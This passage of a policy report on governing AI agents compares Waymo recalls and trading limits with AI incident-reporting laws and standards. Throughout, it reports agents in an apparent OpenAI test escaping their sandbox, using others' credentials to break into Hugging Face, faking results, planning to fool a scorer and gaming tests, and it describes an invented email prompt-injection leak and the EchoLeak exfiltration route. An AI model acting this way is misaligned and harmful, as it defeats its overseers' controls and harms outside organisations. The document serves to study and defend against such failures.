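The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving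 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Thirteen incidents led to the first recall and 11 to the second, but the fleet had grown, so judging whether the June update helped would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The second recall does show that installing an update on every car doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is corrected. OpenAI made a similar mistake on 7 July, when it resumed testing after repairing only the flaw it knew about.

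In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into another of Waymo's repairs, a late 2025 software update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. AI agents need this kind of follow-up, because only evidence from use can show that a behaviour has stopped.

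The school-bus case also depended on outsiders. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Outsiders can see how a car behaves on a public street, but an agent's failure may occur inside a company's private systems and be recorded only in a log.

Taking the cars off freeways is the part of the response that transfers most easily to AI agents. It prevents one kind of harm immediately, before anyone understands the cause, much like switching off an agent's permission to send mail. It works because Waymo can say exactly where a freeway begins and can control every car it owns. The developer of a downloadable model cannot control other people's agents in this way.

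### Algorithmic trading: limits that act before people can

Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second, so a person watching for mistakes will usually be too late. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, addressed this in 2010 by adopting the market access rule. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that appear to be mistakes and any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so customers can't loosen them.

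The checks apply the same limit to a program's order whether a bug, a bad strategy or a typing error caused it.

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had no effective limit in place on 1 August 2012. It had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a disused function, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them.

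According to the SEC, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million as a result.

The SEC found that, before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also had a tool for monitoring risk, but it was not linked to order entry and so couldn't stop anything automatically, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. OpenAI had a similar gap between detection and action on 27 June, when its alert worked but the run continued.

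By a rough calculation, a linked limit of $500 million could have cut Knight's loss from $460 million to about $35 million. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $148 million a minute, so the limit would have stopped the program after about three and a half minutes. The $35 million estimate assumes that losses grew in proportion to the positions. The positions probably didn't grow at a steady rate, so the actual loss could have been quite different, but it would almost certainly have been much less than $460 million.

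The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss. The loss itself did far more damage, pushing the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A trading firm therefore has a strong reason to limit its own programs even without a rule. A company running an agent may have a weaker reason, because much of the harm can fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face.

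The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed, so having a rule was not enough. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that still set limits at unreasonable levels or lacked adequate procedures for changing them during the day. A limit offers little protection if someone can raise it whenever it blocks an order.

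An error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 gives better evidence for hard limits, although it fell under British rules. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it outright. The trader clicked past warnings about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

Agents could have similar limits on spending, emails sent, files copied or machines contacted. A cap on what each of OpenAI's agents could write to the package server might have exposed or slowed them early on. But traders can add up their risk in money, and agents' actions have no common unit. A volume limit also would not stop a small but harmful action, such as sending three confidential emails to the wrong person. And a broker can check every order at a single point, whereas OpenAI's agents got out through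 a server meant to deliver software packages.

### Are these sectors too different from AI?

Four arrangements recur across these sectors: protected reporting, independent investigation, control over changes and hard limits on action. A single office can't easily run all four. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn and hold them responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages candour. For this reason, aviation keeps the safety reports held by NASA away from the FAA, but it still requires airlines to report accidents.

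These arrangements may not transfer to AI agents if they succeeded because operators were few and everyone agreed on what counted as harm. Stable technology is a less convincing explanation for their success. Waymo replaced the driving software across its fleet in two weeks, Knight failed while introducing new code, and the FDA's change plans exist because medical software keeps changing. General-purpose models, however, change in a more troublesome way, because a new one may have abilities that nobody thought to test for.

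The number of operators makes some instruments hard to use, but not all. A few developers supply the models behind most prominent agents, so a regulator could name them in an order, as NHTSA does with car companies. The businesses that deploy agents are far too numerous for that. Pesticide users are similarly scattered, and Wei and Heim describe how reports about pesticides come from farm workers, poison centres, doctors, hospitals and state governments. That network is complicated, and building one for agents would take years. Hard limits are easier to apply widely, because a software company can build them into a product before thousands of customers start using it.

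Disagreement about what counts as harm is the most serious part of the objection. Investigators in other sectors can count crashes, deaths and dollars, but AI incidents had no consensus definition as of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim. Other sectors have also had to revise their definitions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then didn't report thefts in which the attacker also took the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim.

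Regulators can also act without measuring harm. Waymo's freeway recalls were based on cars entering lanes they should have stayed out of. The equivalent for an agent is an action beyond its authorisation, which a log can record whether or not anyone was hurt. This requires someone to write down in advance what the agent may do.

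## Which agent failures must be reported, and what should a report contain?

It would be workable to require a report whenever an agent exceeds its authorisation, but most AI reporting laws require one only after serious harm. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face was either. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California officials said the incident didn't meet their state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

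### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the definition's four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produced), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
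2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

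California's law has applied since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and set a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. They add that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

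Arnold and Llerena describe the state laws as requiring little more in a report than the date and a brief summary. This makes the high threshold harder to justify, because a rule that requires only a few sentences could reasonably cover many more events than one that requires a full investigation.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and systems. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

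| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider of a high-risk AI system |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying general-purpose model |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
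| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

The dates for Article 73 come from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The EU postponed the high-risk requirements but kept the original start date for Article 73's reporting rules, so these rules will probably have little effect until the high-risk requirements apply.

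Article 55 gives very little detail on how to report. A voluntary code of practice provides it, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories have five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. In November 2025 the European Commission added a reporting template for the models Article 55 covers. The template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

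For high-risk systems, the Commission published separate draft guidance and a draft form in September 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as partly an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. This works only if companies report events before the worst harm occurs, and the act's definition of a serious incident makes early reporting difficult.

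### Was the break-in a critical safety incident?

The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three state categories do not apply. This includes the third, even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents in the everyday sense. Only the fourth could apply, and the incident would have to meet every part of it.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public record didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means of solving the task. Deception is easier to argue since METR's August findings that most of the agents hoped to fool a scorer and that some transcripts contained faked results.

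**To subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents escaped the sandbox, which was a control, by exploiting software flaws, which isn't obviously deceptive. When they used other people's credentials, they deceived Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Their plan to fool the scorer fits the wording better, but OpenAI wasn't running the check they had in mind.

The condition that the behaviour occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it is probably met. Arnold and Llerena see no sign that OpenAI designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

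**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does expressly include a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the conduct must also threaten harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and copying four code repositories is weak evidence of such a threat.

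The California officials' conclusion is therefore defensible. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026.

### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

OpenAI could argue that the AI Act didn't apply at all. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. Küsters relies on this exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and adds that Article 55's reporting duty applies to models on the market.

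The argument has two weaknesses. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. Second, the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. If they helped cause the break-in and it qualified as a serious incident, OpenAI had to report it even if the research model was exempt.

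A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

| Harm | Application to the break-in |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and restored its systems |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible if the agents obtained personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU |
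| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, since the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code |

Commentators disagree about whether the incident was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was, but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover the attack. They also note that the Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

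The case for reporting is stronger here than under state law. "Serious harm to property" can reasonably include the takeover of a company's servers, indirect harm is enough, and nobody has to prove that the agents were deceptive. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice and so accepted a procedure for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But a court could still decide that stolen data and a costly clean-up don't amount to serious property harm.

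HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that data-protection law can also require a breach of personal data to be reported, even when no human attacker was involved. That duty falls mainly on the organisation responsible for the data, so Hugging Face might have had to report what happened to its users' information, but it could not have explained why OpenAI's agents had attacked.

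OpenAI's reporting has varied. It reported the Hugging Face break-in and its agents' takeover of a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a code repository for the Ruby programming language, when the Commission spoke to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

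A regulator can still investigate after a company files a report. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

### Why a harm threshold comes too late

By the time agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had been having near misses for more than two months, including the takeover of its package server in June. None of this caused the kind of harm that either definition requires.

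If the law had covered near misses and the deadline had started on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the test, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began. California's 15-day rule would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Even the earlier report would have helped only if the authority had asked OpenAI to stop the run, or if writing it had made OpenAI's leaders notice what their staff had found.

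A harm threshold also requires companies to know too much before they report. Under the fourth state category, a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a report should help answer these questions. They would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event. The duty would then cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures.

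Other definitions include near misses. Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for an event that caused harm and "hazard" for one that could plausibly lead to harm. A law could use these two terms to require a prompt report for an incident and a simpler one for a hazard.

The other gap is internal testing, which a reporting rule misses if it starts only when a model goes on sale. Outsiders know least about a model during this period. A developer's most capable models are usually the ones it hasn't released, and it may run them with fewer safeguards to measure what they can do. Arnold and Llerena expect the difference between internal and public models to grow as developers use AI in their own research.

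Without a clear duty to report, companies choose when to disclose failures. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

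### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers change the state and EU rules in seven ways:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
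5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought OpenAI's May and June events within the rules. The fourth addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when it could see an AI agent in its systems but didn't know whose it was. The third and fifth depend on each other, since an independent investigator can do little if the developer has deleted the logs.

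The seventh, sharing information, is the easiest to overlook. According to GovAI, the EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. Arnold and Llerena find a similar problem in some state laws, which restrict what a state may share about companies' internal use of models. A state agency that receives evidence of a national-security risk may be unable to act on it, so it needs a lawful way to tell the federal government. The AI Act already allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries if they sign an agreement.

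### Volume, secrecy and the fear of reporting

A rule requiring companies to report near misses could overwhelm an authority with reports. For example, a rule that treated every message on the OpenAI agents' board as a separate event would be useless. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether the same failure counts again when it recurs. They also warn that extra reports burden the receiving authority, particularly if staff have to read each one.

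A developer can avoid most of this problem by filing one report for each underlying failure and updating it. Events that stay inside the sandbox could go into a periodic summary, but the developer would need to report promptly and separately any case where an agent obtains credentials it shouldn't have or reaches an outside system. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic, aggregated reporting for less urgent events. When a full report would distract engineers from stopping the harm, they suggest sending a simple notice first.

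Confidentiality is a harder problem because a useful report may contain customers' messages, trade secrets or a working attack. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises a system that must report incidents, hoping that the report will reveal confidential information. Publishing only totals does not fully protect this information, because an attacker could submit carefully chosen false reports and subtract them from the total to learn about a competitor. If companies use agents to write or analyse reports, someone could attack those agents too.

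One recommendation is to separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. Reports could use broad categories instead of free text, but if the categories are too broad, an engineer won't be able to work out what to fix. A regulator could receive the full account and publish a less detailed version.

A company may also fear giving evidence against itself. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission helps a little, but a claimant can still use the facts in the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes legal protection against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

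Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation law, which requires reports but protects the people who make them and removes their names from the reports. AI companies should get some protection for reporting, but not immunity for the whole incident. A regulator could promise not to fine a developer for promptly reporting its own mistake, while still letting Hugging Face recover its costs. Otherwise a developer could use a report to make its victim pay for the damage.

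A reporting duty would do the most damage if it discouraged companies from looking for problems. A developer that runs no risk assessment has no assessment to report, and one that doesn't monitor its test runs may honestly say it was unaware that an agent had escaped. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, and the same reasoning supports minimum requirements for monitoring. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have required OpenAI to monitor its agents' reasoning during research runs.

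Outsiders provide a partial check on developers. Researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the breakout on the German wiki. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting system that accepts evidence from users, researchers and victims makes it riskier for a developer to ignore failures.

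### What an investigator needs to know

State reports can be a few lines long because the laws require little information about causes. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a fuller report on the July break-in should answer, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the task pushed the agents towards cheating. They also ask about earlier incidents and the safeguards planned before testing restarts.

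Ezell and colleagues offer a way to organise the causes. They trace an incident through three kinds of factor:

- *System factors* come from how companies built the agent. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools, or a web page with hidden instructions.
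- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The label doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In their example of cognitive errors, a coding agent is adding payments to a website. It might overlook an existing part of the program (observation), or fail to realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out error handling (action). A customer whose payment didn't go through would see little difference between these failures, but they may need different repairs.

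These categories don't match the split between model and software. For example, scaffolding is software and training shapes the model, but both are system factors. A report should therefore name the layer (model or software) as well as the factor, so that readers know who can fix the failure.

To find the factors, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
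|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with private information removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, public documentation, and non-sensitive settings | Training and change records, and secure access to the same version for a reconstruction |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, what it can do and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, and how the agent gained access |

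The logs should include the model's written reasoning, which may show whether it detected a malicious instruction. But Ezell and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action, and that penalising a model during training for mentioning cheating can lead it to hide its cheating.

Investigators also need logs to be kept long enough to examine. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic, which keeps customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detects a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for nothing to be stored. If OpenAI's package server had kept records for only 30 days, the record of an agent's first file, written on 20 April, would have been gone two months before investigators found the stolen credentials on 20 July.

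The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory. Longer storage costs more and exposes more personal data, so a sensible rule would be to keep ordinary logs briefly but preserve them as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

### What agents add to the form

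With input from 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues listed the information to report about security incidents involving agents. The list includes items that a report on a chatbot would not have, such as a record of everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and the chain of delegation from the person who gave the order to the agent that acted. It also distinguishes what an agent could do from what it did. For example, an assistant may have permission to use 20 tools but use only two, or it may nominally need approval to act even though a user has turned off the approval requests.

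If several agents worked together, the report should include their messages and the role of each. A fault may arise only from their interaction, even when every component works as expected on its own. Each agent's role would have been difficult to report in OpenAI's case, because the agents shared a credential, which alone couldn't show which of them had acted.

Official forms are less demanding. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) asks separately for the dates when an incident occurred, when it was detected and when the company realised it was reportable. This makes it harder to hide a slow response. But Sidhu and colleagues criticise the Commission's approach for asking mainly about effects on users. An incident can also affect organisations that aren't users, such as Hugging Face, which did not use OpenAI's agents,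 or a law firm whose emails leak through somebody else's assistant.

Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which lets a company mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown and correct it in a later report. It also separates the description of what happened from the suspected causes. That matters for compound failures, because investigators can easily stop looking after they find the first plausible cause and miss the second.

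### A sample report

The following invented report combines these ideas. It covers the third version of the accountancy leak, in which a hidden instruction and an unnecessary permission together exposed confidential emails. The software company that built the assistant files the report nine days after the leak, as a follow-up to a shorter notice.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An accountant asked for a summary of the weekend's mail. The assistant also forwarded the last ten messages to an outside address | Known |
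| Timing | Leak at 09:14 on day 1; client complained on day 3; firm switched off sending on day 3. The recipient still has the messages | Known |
| Model | A developer's hosted model, in the version current on day 1 | Estimated |
| Software | Assistant version 4.2 with mail connector 1.8 | Known |
| Tools | Available: read inbox, send to any address. Used: both | Known |
| Autonomy | The assistant could send mail without approval, and did | Known |
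| Source of the instruction | Hidden text in an incoming email; the assistant acted through the accountant's account | Known |
| Memory | The assistant saved no instructions for later sessions | Known |
| People affected | Six clients, none of them users of the assistant | Estimated |
| Software cause | The administrator had left sending on, and no code checked the recipient | Known |
| Model cause | The model followed the hidden text. It may have mistaken the text for the user's request, or recognised it and complied | Unknown |
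| Replay | Sending on: 7 leaks in 20 tries. Sending off: none in 20. Newer model with sending on: 1 in 20 | Known |
| Repairs | Firm switched off sending; software company warned customers with the same setting; model developer is investigating | Known |
| Evidence withheld | Clients' messages and the text of the attack, both available to investigators | Known |

The replay row is the most useful for deciding who should do what, because 20 tries with each setup are enough to show that both layers matter.

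The software company can't fill in the row on why the model acted as it did, because the reasoning trace is on the developer's servers and only the developer can say exactly which version was running. A form filled in by one party will leave such gaps, so the rules should require the developer to answer a deployer's questions within a fixed time or send its part directly to the authority.

None of the frontier-model laws would require this report, and an email assistant would not normally be a high-risk system under Article 73. The Cyber Resilience Act might require a report because a stranger exploited the product, and data-protection law might require another, but neither is designed to find out why the model followed the instructions in the email.

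### Agents built on open models

Rules for frontier developers cover only a small part of the market for agents. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's law also relies on the resources used in training. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such thresholds can't account for agents. A small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a much larger one that can only answer questions. Matias and Zhang would look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

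A reporting duty placed only on developers will also miss many incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers can't see what happens on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to hand over.

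Reporting requirements could reasonably begin with frontier developers, because there are few of them, they can afford the work, and outsiders know least about their unreleased models. Asking every small business with an email assistant to write a root-cause analysis would produce many poor reports.

But the duty could follow the supply chain, as Matias and Zhang recommend, and still require more of some parties than of others. A deployer could send a short notice to the company that built its agent. That company would look for the same failure among its other customers, report serious cases to an authority, and pass evidence about the model to the model's developer. If someone builds an agent at home from a downloaded model, the victim will probably be the first to report a failure. The victim was also first in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI identified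 the agents as its own.

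## What would technical standards for agents require?

A technical standard has to be precise enough for someone to check whether a product meets it. A standard for agents might require a mail assistant to have only the permissions it needs, or a coding agent to keep logs it can't alter. Most standards are voluntary, but governments, courts and insurers can attach consequences to ignoring them. Most controls now proposed for agents concern the software layer, because permissions are much easier to check than how a model will behave.

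### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

Procurement is often the quickest way to get suppliers to adopt a standard. A government can refuse to buy software that doesn't meet the standard, and suppliers may then sell the compliant version to everyone. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises institutions to take part early in NIST's work on agents, before the results influence procurement and supervision. But a government can easily drop a purchasing condition, as the White House budget office did in January 2026 with its secure-development form.

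The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This is known in EU law as a *presumption of conformity*. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its approach meets the requirements.

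These standards are late. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, but the drafts on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity had not yet reached that stage. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year.

In a negligence case, a court can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following common practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few other owners supplied them. Some legislatures give standards more weight. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a defence to certain data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's.

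Insurers can also make controls a condition of cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

### The proposed controls

| Control | What it requires | Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Each agent has its own credential, linked to whoever is responsible for it | Software | An intruder can use somebody else's |
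| Inventory | A current list of agents and what they can access | Software | It omits agents nobody has found |
| Least privilege | Only the access a task needs | Software | Some tasks need dangerous access |
| Approval before irreversible actions | A person confirms payments, deletions or outgoing messages | Software | People approve without reading |
| Tamper-proof logs | Records the agent can't change or delete | Software | An entry can be false when written |
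| Shutdown | Someone can stop the agent and cancel its credentials | Software | Code it left elsewhere may keep running |
| Behavioural testing | Trials with attacks and difficult tasks, repeated after changes | Model, in combination with its software | Results may not hold in another setting |

If each agent had had its own identity instead of a shared credential, OpenAI could have seen in July which agent wrote each file and cut that agent off. Separate identities would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents got in with its users' credentials. An identity scheme would have exposed them only if the site could tell agents from people and refused agents without identification.

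Logs described as "tamper-proof" are usually tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected but not prevented. A program calculates a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine prevents an attacker from recalculating the whole chain undetected.

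Fingerprinting a log protects it after it is written but doesn't make it true. A fingerprinted log would have preserved the faked results that METR found in some transcripts. Catching a fake requires comparing the agent's log with a second one, kept by the machine that received the command.

A standard needs to account for the time and attention that approval takes. Suppose the accountancy firm's assistant drafts 150 replies a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking would take 50 minutes a day, and after a week of harmless drafts the person would probably stop reading them. Approval works better if the firm reserves it for unusual actions that it can't undo, such as sending an attachment to a new address.

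### What least privilege would have stopped

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. They wrote that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle's effect on the three versions of the email leak depends on what counts as the job.

In the third version, where the accountant wanted only a summary, least privilege would have stopped the assistant from forwarding the ten messages. But if the firm also uses the assistant to answer clients, a permanent setting has to allow sending. The permissions would have to change with the task, with read-only access during a summary and permission to write only to the original sender during a reply. Ordinary code has to make that switch, for example when the accountant clicks "summarise". If the model chose its own permissions,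 a hidden instruction could cause it to choose broad ones. Nannini and colleagues likewise identify handling privilege minimisation outside the generative model as a cybersecurity challenge specific to agents.

Least privilege helps less in the second version, where the assistant pasted three messages into a reply to a stranger. The assistant needed to write to the stranger. Limiting its access to the current conversation would have kept it from reading those messages, but would also have stopped it from using last month's correspondence to answer a real client. A standard could require this limit by default and let the firm widen access for known contacts.

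No setting at the firm would have prevented the first version, in which the connector returned a law firm's mail. The software company could have applied the principle to the connector by giving each request a key to only one customer's mailbox. The mix-up would then probably have produced an error message.

Even a read-only assistant can do harm. Hidden text could make it state in a summary that a supplier has changed bank accounts, and the accountant might then pay a thief. Data can also leak through a route that nobody listed as a permission. In EchoLeak, the attack put private data into an image's address, and the user's software then requested the image automatically.

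### Why a model's behaviour is harder to certify

An inspector can turn off an agent's permission to send messages, try to send one, and expect the software to block it every time. A test of the model gives a success rate for particular inputs, and that rate can stop applying when the agent's environment changes.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then used at *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Even an accurate certificate of its performance in Anthropic's offices would have been misleading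 about how it would perform at the newspaper.

*Regulating AI Agents* considers the AI Act's requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness poorly suited to measuring whether an agent does its job, though robustness comes closest. Accuracy is easier to define for a program that reads X-rays, where each scan has a right answer, than for an agent that runs a shop, where a sensible decision can still lose money.

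A capable model may also tailor its behavior to the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they withheld answers they expected a scorer to reject. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, passing the test makes it look safer than it is in use.

Certification can still work for narrow claims. A tester could certify that a named model version, in a given mail assistant with given permissions, resisted a known set of attacks at a stated rate. The certificate should expire when the model, tools or permissions change. It would help buyers compare mail assistants, but wouldn't show that the underlying model is safe.

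### NIST's work and the Stop Rogue AI Act

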